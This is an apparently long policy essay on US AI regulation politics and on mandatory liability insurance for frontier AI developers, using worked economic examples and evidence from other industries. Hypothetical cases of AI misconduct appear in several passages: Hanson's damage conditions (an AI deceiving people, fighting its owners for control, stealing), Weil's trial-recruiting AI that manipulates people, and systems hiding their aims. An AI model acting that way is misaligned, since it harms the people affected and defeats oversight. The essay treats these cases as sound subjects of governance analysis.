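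The AI industry eventually has to persuade voters, and its campaign spending may put them off. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which voters in key states viewed the AI industry's campaign money more negatively than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

AI companies do not always oppose regulation. Rozen (2026), in *Lawmakers Call for New AI Rules After Anthropic Researchers’ Safety Warnings*, reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI also announced its support for a California law on AI auditors around the time the governor signed it. The company may have thought the law was good, found it tolerable, or seen no hope of stopping it. The public tends to be suspicious of rules drafted by the industry. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent thought such rules were mainly meant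 to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. An advocate who wins a company's acceptance should check what the company got in return, which may be a rule that is easy for it to meet and hard for smaller rivals.

### Who can say no

An ordinary federal law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The Speaker of the House also strongly influences which bills get a vote. George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) shows how such requirements limit change. Each veto player, meaning a person or group whose agreement is required, accepts a new law only if they prefer it to the existing one, so adding a veto player can shrink the set of laws that could pass but never enlarge it.

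Suppose AI laws are rated for strictness from 0 (no new rules) to 10 (a total ban), and the law is now at 0. The president wants a 1, the House majority a 3 and the sixtieth senator a 4. Each prefers whichever law is closer to their ideal, so the president will accept anything below 2. Unless Congress has enough votes to override a veto, nothing stricter can pass, even if most voters want a 7.

The example also shows why a weak law can be hard to repair later. Say Congress passes a law at 1.9. Any stricter law would be further from the president's ideal, and any looser law would be further from what the House and Senate want, so the law stays at 1.9 until an election or a disaster changes somebody's position. They could still fix a drafting mistake that all of them dislike, since they would all gain. Passing a palatable rule first is therefore safer when its flaws are accidents than when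 they were needed to win somebody's consent.

The federal AI bills of 2026 had a good deal of support. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems. House members of both parties had bills on frontier AI and on a human-operated "kill switch". But Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after the November election, and Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared it would give China an advantage. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) that Congress had passed no bill regulating AI by early October, and that progress seemed unlikely until after the midterm elections on November 3. Olson's theory does not fully explain this, since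 part of the industry was asking for rules. Lobbying may have influenced Johnson and Trump, but the immediate obstacle was that they did not agree to act.

Restrictions have done better where fewer people can block them. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres. In September 2026, the country's two largest school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

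Popularity alone doesn't explain this pattern. Independent review before deployment had 89 percent support and did not become federal law. The closest polling on children asked about standards for chatbots, not about removing AI from classrooms, and most voters wanted parents to take the lead. But school districts already decide what students use in class, and they don't need approval from the Senate or the president. AI companies also probably lose far less from a classroom ban than from a rule that could delay a new model.

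### Agreeing to "pause AI"

Concern about AI is unusually bipartisan. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, have both called for federal action. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll described by 商傳媒, 80 percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republican voters supported stricter regulation. The AI Policy Institute found that 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats supported a formal review of models before release. The parties still differ on some goals. In the AP-NORC poll, they disagreed more about the importance of limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries than about keeping AI under human control.

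A slogan such as "pause AI" can hide disagreements among its supporters. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. Someone with that worry could join a "pause AI" march with a person who fears human extinction and a person who lives next to a planned data centre.

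People who want to restrict AI for different reasons would have trouble agreeing on a bill. A ban on training models above a certain amount of computation might reassure people who fear extinction, but it would not stop companies from putting existing AI into trucks. A ban on driverless trucks would leave laboratories free to build something more dangerous. A halt to data centre construction would please people who live nearby, but developers could build abroad or get more out of the computers they already have. Any pause also needs a condition for ending it, and if that condition is "until it is safe", the bill has to specify who decides.

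These people can still form a coalition if each of them prefers the same bill to the current law, even if it is nobody's favourite. Mandatory standards look like the natural compromise because they beat both a ban and no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's survey, but they may be so popular partly because the question left out most of the details. Respondents chose safeguards against AI-made bioweapons and loss of human control without having to choose the tests, who would run them or the penalty for failing. Supporters of putting optimal rules first think these details will decide whether the rule works.

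A poll can help a drafter choose a goal and anticipate which costs or rival bills would draw supporters away, but it can't supply a sensible limit on computation, because few respondents have any basis for picking one. People may also approve of a rule without expecting it to work. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. To find out whether people would still support a rule once it was in a real bill, a pollster would have to describe the bill in a paragraph, state its likely cost, name its main supporters and opponents, and ask respondents to choose between it and the weaker bill that might otherwise pass.

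## How mandatory liability insurance for AI would work

Supporters of optimal rules first most often favor mandatory liability insurance, a version of which the European Parliament proposed in 2020. A developer would pay an annual premium for the risk it creates, rather than pay only after an accident, when it may not have enough money. Legislators would set the liability rule and the required amount of cover. Insurers would then set the premium, inspect the developer, charge it less if it takes precautions, and refuse to cover it if it looks too dangerous.

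### From the liability rule to the premium

Mandatory insurance depends on liability rules because an insurer pays only what its client owes. Weil and Arnold note that a state law requiring insurance would not fix gaps in liability. A company might avoid paying because existing law does not cover the harm, a legislature has granted it a safe harbour (immunity in return for meeting some standard), federal law overrides state law, or victims rarely sue. The premium would then understate the risk. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $20 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. If victims would win compensation only one time in ten, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year and can charge roughly that. The developer's premium is then about a tenth of the expected harm, even if its policy covers everything it owes.

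The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the original *Foom Liability* post, would make the liability strict. Courts already apply strict liability to dynamite and pet tigers because it is hard to say how much care is enough, and he thinks the same is true of an AI that might become powerful very suddenly.

The law also has to specify who is liable when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Weil told Filan in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that a victim could potentially sue all of them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would make only the developer liable, arguing that it can prevent the harm most cheaply.

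Next, somebody has to set the amount of cover. Weil suggested to Filan that a regulator could do this instead of deciding whether to license a model. The regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do and require that much cover, and the developer could release the model if it found insurance it could afford. This brings back part of a problem that liability was supposed to avoid, because the regulator has to estimate H, the size of the harm, though it does not have to know which precautions work or how likely an accident is. Weil concedes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that making this estimate would probably require advances in the science of testing models.

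Insurers have no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price, but Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that they have never waited for such a record. They covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and cyberattacks while they were still gathering data. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage, and it can base that price on the computing power behind a model, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys the model. It would charge more when it had little evidence, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to inspect.

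Weil would have each policy cover a developer for a year, rather than a particular model for its lifetime. The existing policy would cover ordinary updates, but the insurer would have to reassess the risk if the developer started a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights (the numbers someone else needs to run it).

Insurers already sell smaller AI policies. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI risks seen so far. Weil wants developers to carry insurance for much larger losses, which they have little reason to buy unless the law requires it.

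### A firm that cannot pay for its accidents

AI developers have little reason to buy liability insurance because they are judgment-proof against the largest harms, meaning they could not pay the full damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, since that is all they can lose.

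Suppose a firm has $2 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion in harm. A precaution costing $50 million a year would halve that chance, cutting expected harm from $200 million a year to $100 million. Society would gain more than the precaution costs. But the firm can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss would fall from $20 million a year to $10 million. That saving is less than the cost, so the firm skips the precaution.

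The firm will also not choose to insure itself fully. Ignoring the insurer's overheads and profit, $20 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, while going uninsured costs the firm an expected $20 million a year. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that the firm could otherwise leave to its victims.

Now suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover and the insurer charges a risk-priced premium, which rises and falls with the firm's own expected losses. The premium is $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. The precaution costs $50 million and saves the firm $100 million in premiums, so the firm takes it.

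A smaller requirement might not change its decision. Let E be the firm's total exposure, meaning its own assets plus its cover, up to the full $20 billion of harm. Lowering the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent saves the firm

0.005 × E

This reaches $50 million when E is $10 billion.

| Arrangement | Total exposure | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does a $50 million precaution pay? |
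|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $2 billion | $10 million | No |
| $5 billion of cover plus the firm's assets | $7 billion | $35 million | No |
| $8 billion of cover plus the firm's assets | $10 billion | $50 million | Breaks even |
| $20 billion of cover | $20 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| $20 billion of cover at a fixed premium | None that depends on care | $0 | No |

(The table ignores the small amount by which paying a premium reduces the firm's assets.)

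The break-even point is uncomfortably close to the amount of cover insurers sell. Weil told Filan in 2024 that, as he understood it, policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. With that much cover and $2 billion of its own, the firm would save $60 million by halving the risk. It would therefore take the $50 million precaution but refuse one that cost $80 million, even though that would still be worth its price to society.

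Insurance also affects whether the firm stays in the business. Suppose the work earns it $120 million a year before any of these costs. Without insurance, the firm expects to lose $20 million to lawsuits, so it continues. But even with the precaution, which costs $50 million, the work would still cause $100 million in expected harm, for a total cost to society of $150 million a year. A fully insured firm would bear that full cost, so it would stop.

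The insurer can also refuse to sell cover, which matters most when a developer sincerely believes that its system is safe. Strict liability does little to slow such a developer, because it expects never to pay. Weil argued to Filan that an insurance requirement adds a more cautious decision-maker. Peter McCluskey, who replied to Hanson in an essay with the same title, was also concerned about overconfident developers. He was not very worried that a leading laboratory would knowingly run a 5 percent risk of killing everyone. He worried more about one that wrongly believed its system was safe. Its insurer would see a 5 percent chance of a minor war where McCluskey saw a 5 percent chance of extinction, but could still refuse the policy despite badly misjudging the worst case.

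### What the insurer has to see

The incentive disappears if the insurer cannot observe the precaution. If the premium is $200 million whatever the firm does, the firm gains nothing by spending another $50 million, because the insurer pays for all the harm. Without insurance, the firm had $10 million to gain, so the insurance requirement leaves it with less reason to take care. This is moral hazard, the weakening of care that follows when someone else pays for losses.

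Shavell gave the example of an electric utility with $200 million in assets that has to buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The insurer can easily check whether the plant has a safety device, but it may find it much harder to tell how well the utility trains its operators. The utility therefore has less reason to train them than if its own $200 million were at stake. Much of AI safety looks more like training operators than installing a device. An insurer can read the results of a safety test, but it may not know how hard the developer looked for problems or whether staff ignored a warning.

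Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a less obvious effect. Even if an accident would bankrupt the firm with or without insurance, paying a premium leaves it with less to lose, and so with less reason to take precautions. In the example, $5 billion of cover at a fixed premium of $50 million leaves the firm with $1.95 billion. The precaution is then worth slightly less to it, $9.75 million instead of $10 million.

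A government could instead require a minimum level of assets. The firm would then be risking its own money, so moral hazard would not arise. But a $20 billion minimum would shut out the $2 billion firm even if its work were worth $1 billion a year to society and it could easily pay for the expected harm. Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, but that either may be better when they cannot.

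His model assumes that precautions make accidents less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, consider precautions that make accidents smaller, and find that banning judgment-proof parties from the activity can be best. Some AI safeguards make accidents smaller, such as containment that limits how far a failing system can spread.

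Even an insurer that has full information about its clients may be slow to discover that its prices are wrong. If the yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent, an insurer has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. One that charges half the proper premium could win every client and look successful for a decade. Weil argues that insurers make money by pricing accurately, since they pay claims if they charge too little and lose clients if they charge too much. This corrects car insurance prices within months, but for rare accidents the correction depends heavily on the rules about how much capital insurers must hold. Weil lists adequate capital among his conditions, together with cost-sharing that leaves the developer some of the losses. Whether insurers have made their clients safer in other industries is an empirical question.

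### Harms too large to insure

COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Weil accepts that no private pool of capital could cover an AI catastrophe of that size. The insurer would go bankrupt just as its client would, so it has no financial reason to charge for harm beyond what it could pay. He therefore wants the insurance requirement to cover only what he calls the insurable layer.

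For the rest, he argues in part that the same precautions often prevent both smaller harms and catastrophes. He cites the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which involved weakened safeguards and a breach of containment, the same kinds of failure that could lead to something far worse. But this argument does not cover precautions that matter only in a catastrophe. Hanson, Weil and Trout have each proposed a way to charge developers for that part of the risk.

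Hanson starts from near misses. His catastrophe requires a long list of things to go wrong together, so he expects many incidents in which only some of them do. If developers owe more the closer an incident comes to the full list, they will try to avoid all of it. In *Foom Liability*, the damages are

D = (M + H)F^N

where H is the harm to the victims and N is how many of eight conditions contributed to it. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, underwent a great change in its values, fought its owners for control of itself or stole from others, and that its owners monitored it negligently. M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier above one. Hanson leaves both for others to argue over.

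Suppose M is $100 million and F is 2. An accident that does $50 million of harm and meets none of the conditions costs the developer $150 million. If it meets three conditions, it costs $1.2 billion, and if it meets all eight, it costs $38.4 billion. Because of M, an accident that met all eight conditions would cost the developer about $25.9 billion even if it did only $1 million of harm. The developer would owe nothing for a frightening test that harmed nobody, since the formula adjusts damages in a lawsuit and somebody has to be able to sue.

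Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told Filan that the formula would limit discretion less than it appears to, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. For example, a jury's decision about whether a system was "self-improving" would determine whether the damages doubled. Weil also saw no good reason to give every condition the same weight.

McCluskey wanted $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance cover. He guessed that a penalty of about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, would be appropriate if an AI seriously attempted world conquest and was shut down before it clearly harmed anyone innocent. Since no company could pay for the worst outcomes, he guessed that liability would supply only a tenth of the ideal incentive. A developer would then take a precaution only if each dollar spent on it prevented more than ten dollars of expected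 harm. Some very good precautions would still meet that test, and McCluskey thought the reduced incentive was worth having.

Weil proposes punitive damages based on an estimate of the risk. In one example, an AI running a clinical trial struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Their case shows that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system with the same fault might have waited for a better opportunity. The court would make the developer pay for the injuries and for having risked a catastrophe.

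In his conversation with Filan, Weil gave the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US agencies use, the developer should owe $81 billion. That would be the right award if every such system caused one near miss that reached a court. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $810 billion, which hardly any company could pay.

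The proposal therefore depends on how common near misses are. Weil calculates that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. If policies stop at $10 billion, those limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion. Even the higher limit is less than COVID-19 cost one country. The most worrying systems might also produce the fewest near misses, because a system that is good at hiding its aims has less reason to reveal them early. Weil says that if near misses turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve models before release, much as they approve medicines.

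Courts would also have to change the law. They now generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits how far these can exceed ordinary damages. Trout thinks Weil's plan might be unconstitutional. He also expects courts' estimates of risk to vary so much that a developer might consider lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

Trout's alternative is a government scheme that charges developers before anything goes wrong. Every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would put a dollar value on various disasters, and surveyed experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities. If the experts gave a run a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee for that disaster would be $100 million. The government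 would promise to cover the losses, but that promise would be meaningless for extinction, so the fee for that risk would only be a tax.

Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout proposes to pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 percent of experts put the chance of a disaster above 1 percent, but on average they predicted that only 25 percent would. The information score for that answer is the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.25, or about 0.47, while the score for the opposite answer is the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.75, or about −0.22. Under the theory's assumptions, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do so. Trout would therefore fill most of the survey with independent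 experts, and might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to fund, and the government would add more money to projects with many backers. Under the usual version of this matching rule, if four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. It would add nothing if a single developer gave the whole $4 million.

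The scheme's fees may not reward developers for taking care. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear plants once paid for government cover because they depended on a plant's maximum power, and so rewarded no precaution except limiting that power. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computation, and his sample survey question has experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. A developer that spent $50 million on better containment would pay the same fee as a careless rival using the same amount of computation, unless the experts assessed each developer separately. The scheme therefore seems to need individual fees, which Trout does mention.

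Weil and Trout mainly disagree about when anyone can measure AI risk. Weil and Arnold call a tax on the risk impractical because nobody can measure it in advance, whereas a court can examine what went wrong. But the insurers in Weil's proposal would also have to price the risk in advance. If they can do that well enough for a $10 billion policy, it is harder to argue that a panel of experts could not price the risk of larger losses at all.

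Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. This would give victims more assets to claim against, but it would encourage care less than it might seem. If five firms with $2 billion each shared the liability in the worked example, one firm's $50 million precaution would save the group $50 million, but that firm would still save only $10 million. The other four would need some way to make it act, such as a right to inspect it.

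### Insurers in place of verifiers

In 2026 several legislatures were considering a different kind of private oversight, by independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are private bodies that a government approves to check AI developers or their models against safety standards. Ball's proposal for private governance is one version of this approach. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

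Connecticut has gone furthest. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with at most five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure success. If a developer's model passes, the developer can use that as evidence when someone sues over an injury or property damage of the kind the IVO checked for. The developer can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency, or if the developer acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

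Weil objects that under such schemes developers would typically choose and pay their own examiners. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for a favourable rating. The state could withdraw approval from a lenient IVO, but it would need expertise to detect leniency, and that is the expertise it was trying to get from the private sector.

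Weil would give the IVOs' role to insurers. They could employ the same specialists, or even hire an IVO, but they would lose money if the assessment was too generous. His precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could injure. But a company that buys an AI system may care much less about harm to strangers.

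The objection has less force against Connecticut's pilot than against California's failed SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from tort suits. In Connecticut, a certificate is only evidence that a jury can reject, so a lenient one is worth less. The pilot also requires applicants to explain how they will avoid conflicts of interest, and the state can drop an IVO if a model it verified causes the harm the IVO was checking for because of a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. Still, the IVO would lose only its place in the pilot, while an insurer that made the same mistake might owe billions.

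Weil says Congress could make the change by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight. This would combine the two strategies by attaching a carefully designed incentive to a bill that already has supporters. But an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor in a catastrophe larger than it could pay for. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight.

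### Misuse, open weights and unclear causes

Many AI harms will involve a user who breaks the developer's rules. The protection from tort suits that Ball proposes would cover such misuse, but not harm from a developer's own use of its models or breaches of statutes such as civil rights law. The more of the risk that comes from users, the more this protection would weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose misuse accounts for half of the risk in the worked example, and the $50 million precaution works equally well against misuse and accidents. The fully insured firm would then save only $50 million by taking the precaution, instead of $100 million. Since that only matches the precaution's price, the firm would have no financial reason to take it.

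Weil argues that developers should pay for harm caused by misuse because they can help prevent it. AI developers can build safeguards that block some uses and allow others, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. This seems right for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut off a customer.

The case for mandatory insurance is less convincing once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can then remove the safeguards, and neither the developer nor its insurer can recall the model. A court might still hold the developer liable for what a modified version does, but an insurer would presumably charge so much for a risk it could no longer monitor that some developers would in effect be banned from publishing. If publishing a model helps competitors catch up, and a leading laboratory then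 rushes out something dangerous, Weil sees no plausible suit against the company that published. A judgment would also have little effect on a foreign developer with few assets in the victim's country, unless governments agreed to enforce each other's judgments.

Victims also have to prove what caused the harm. Weil and Arnold expect that people will generally be able to trace AI harms to particular systems, unlike the harm from a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. *Catastrophic Liability* is more pessimistic, citing medicine, where the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to establish causation even with a narrow task and a human in charge. Both could be right about different harms. A chatbot's conversation with one user leaves a transcript, but nobody could bring a tort suit over a general increase in misinformation.

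Better records would help victims prove their claims in court, but insurers may not require AI developers to keep them. An insurer wants to know how risky a developer is before selling it a policy. After an accident, however, the insurer pays less if the victim lacks evidence. A legislature that relies on insurance should therefore require these records by law.

### When nobody will sell the cover

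McCluskey first thought Hanson's proposal amounted to a near-total ban. After more thought, he gave a 5 percent chance to a lasting ban on the most advanced AI and 55 percent to a leaky one, in which established laboratories postponed risky training while clever start-ups avoided the legal definition of risky research. He thought a leaky ban might give safety researchers one to five more years but leave more AI work to reckless developers. He gave 10 percent to the outcome he hoped for, in which insurers first asked for more than $10 billion and were selling policies for $3 billion within about two years. These are guesses, and he assumed that countries had reached some international agreement.

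Weil does not object if a developer cannot afford its premium, since that is how the system steers companies away from activities that do society more harm than good. This reasoning holds if the premium is close to the expected harm. But suppose the insurer cannot tell whether the firm in the example has a 1 percent or a 5 percent chance of an accident, and charges for 5 percent to be safe. The premium is then $1 billion instead of $200 million, and a project worth $500 million a year stops even if the lower figure is correct. If no insurer will write a policy above $10 billion, a $20 billion requirement stops every firm that lacks the assets to make up the difference, however careful it is and without any insurer having judged its safety.

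The government could start with a lower requirement and raise it as the market grows, or cover losses above a certain level itself. It already shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with insurers, up to $100 billion a year. But public money weakens the incentive again unless the developer pays a fee based on its risk, which raises Trout's problem of how to set the fee.

In most of the statutes that Shavell examined, a company can meet the insurance requirement with its own assets. If an AI law allowed this, a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would not need a policy. It would still have good reason to avoid a $20 billion accident, but no insurer would inspect it or be able to refuse it cover, so only its smaller rivals would have an insurer to check their overconfidence. McCluskey put the chance that the rule would be ineffective at 20 percent, and named self-insurance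 as one possible reason. To keep this check on the richest developers, a legislature would have to make them buy a substantial part of their cover from an outside insurer.

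## Whether insurers make the insured more careful

The net regulatory effect of insurance is the care that insurers induce minus the care lost to moral hazard. A duty to insure reduces harm if this effect is positive. If it is negative, the duty makes accidents more common, although victims are more likely to be compensated.

In the worked example, full cover gave the judgment-proof firm more reason to take care if its premium followed its risk, and less if its premium was fixed. Real premiums fall somewhere between the two, so only evidence from other industries can show whether insurance usually makes firms more or less careful.

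### Conditions for a positive effect

The term comes from Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025). Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that would probably gain from a mandate. The company did not fund the paper, which reports a good deal of evidence against insurers.

Trout first asks what already makes companies too careless. They may be unable to pay for the harm they do, expect a government bailout, be racing a rival or be overconfident. If none of these apply, insurers have nothing to correct, and the only effect of insurance on care is moral hazard. If any apply, the result depends on how hard insurers work to reduce losses.

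| | Insurers tend to reduce harm more | Insurers tend to reduce harm less |
|---|---|---|
| Client | A few large companies | Many consumers or small businesses |
| Risk | Catastrophes that insurers have thought of | Crime, harm that surfaces decades later, shocks nobody foresaw |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual (an insurer that its clients own) | A generalist, or a subsidiary of the client |
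| Market | Concentrated, so the insurer keeps the benefit of its safety research | Competitive, so rivals can copy the research |
| Liability | Clear and strict | Vague, or dependent on industry custom |

The table includes liability because an insurer wants to reduce claims, which is not quite the same as reducing harm. Trout cites research that found insurers covering employers against discrimination suits mostly coached those employers to avoid being sued. Strict liability leaves lawyers less to argue about, so preventing accidents becomes the better investment.

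Trout thinks insurers could do a lot to make frontier AI developers more careful about catastrophic harm to outsiders, but much less about small, frequent harm to customers, who can take their business elsewhere. He does not expect insurers to reduce catastrophic risk in this way unless a law makes developers buy large amounts of cover for specific catastrophes from an outside insurer.

His reasons differ from the usual argument about firms that cannot pay. Insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay themselves. In 2025 he thought such a bill might bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic, but both are much larger now. He expects insurers to help mainly by being more cautious than the founders of AI companies, and by paying for safety research that no developer wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too. If he is right,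 studies of small firms that escape their debts through bankruptcy apply only roughly to the largest developers.

### Fuel tanks

The most detailed study concerns leaks from underground fuel tanks, mostly at petrol stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak, either by buying at least $1 million of private insurance or by joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner the same fee per tank, typically about $100 a year. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. Illinois's fund also became insolvent, but the state kept it going by raising the fuel tax.

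Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the three states using records of about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, risk-priced | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
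| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that comes to roughly 3,200 fewer leaks and $400 million less in cleanup costs. The share of stations that closed was almost the same in both states, so closures don't explain the difference.

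Insurance prices are a plausible explanation. One major insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more to buy but saved the owner over $5,300 in premiums (in present value) during its life. Another insurer refused to cover a typical 1975 system of bare steel tanks.

The effect might be smaller than it looks. Michigan had older tanks and a higher leak rate to begin with, so it had more room to improve. A federal deadline also forced owners everywhere to protect or close their old steel tanks by the end of 1998, so private insurance may partly have brought forward work that would have happened anyway. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because inspectors check the ground whenever an owner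 removes a tank, and the fine for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day.

A more important limitation for AI policy is that everyone in the study had either risk-priced insurance or flat-priced public cover. The study therefore shows that pricing by risk matters a great deal, but not whether insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

Insurers also had two advantages that they would lack with AI. They could see whether a tank was steel or fibreglass, and they could learn from thousands of leaks how much the material affected the risk. They could also reach owners the government could not. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines fail because small firms go bankrupt, and that firms ignore safety mandates. Michigan had 21 full-time tank inspectors in the 1990s and about 25,000 facilities at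 the start of the decade. A regulator could keep permanent staff at every frontier AI developer, so insurers have less of an advantage over government with AI.

### Oil wells

Texas provides a more relevant test, because many of its oil and gas producers had no outside cover before the state required it. A 2001 law made them buy private bonds to cover environmental damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. Premiums depended on a producer's finances and safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to compare small producers, which could have escaped a large cleanup bill through bankruptcy, with large ones, which could not.

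The small producers' environmental results improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. *Risky business* (2019), a summary by the American Economic Association, compares violations of water protection rules in the two years before and after the law. Small drillers' violations fell noticeably, while large drillers' hardly changed. Some of the improvement came about because the small firms with the worst records left.

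This is good evidence that required cover can have a positive net effect on firms that could not otherwise pay. It also suggests that the effect on a very rich AI developer might be small, as it was for the large drillers. A bond also differs somewhat from ordinary insurance because the issuer can normally reclaim what it pays from the producer, which leaves the producer with more reason to be careful than a fully insured firm would have.

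Firms can also move a risky asset to somebody with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells with low revenue were especially likely to pass to firms with low revenue. The wells then produced about as much as before, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. An AI developer might similarly have a thinly funded partner do its riskiest training. A mandate would discourage this if it applied to any company, however small, that trained a sufficiently powerful model.

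### Cars

Evidence from car insurance suggests, by contrast, that insurance can make people less careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. Dangerous roads might lead more people to buy insurance, so Cohen and Dehejia used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate changes in insurance that had some other cause. They concluded that insurance increased traffic deaths. *On the Road Again*, which covers US states from 1982 to 2006, found that states that raised the compulsory minimum amount of cover tended to have higher death rates, other things being equal.

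Cohen and Dehejia also found that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents, raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. This finding is about liability, and it supports the view that people take more care when they have to pay for harm. But Trout reports that the wider research comparing no-fault states with others has found no conclusive evidence of more accidents.

The effect should be worse for drivers than for AI developers because a car insurer with millions of customers cannot supervise each one. Car insurers traditionally learned about bad driving mainly from crashes and traffic offences, but newer devices let them watch people drive. Trout cites a study in which drivers who accepted monitoring became 30 percent safer. An insurer would give far more attention to a developer with a $2 billion policy than to any driver. But if the insurer could not tell good safety work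 from bad, the developer would be in much the same position as an unmonitored driver.

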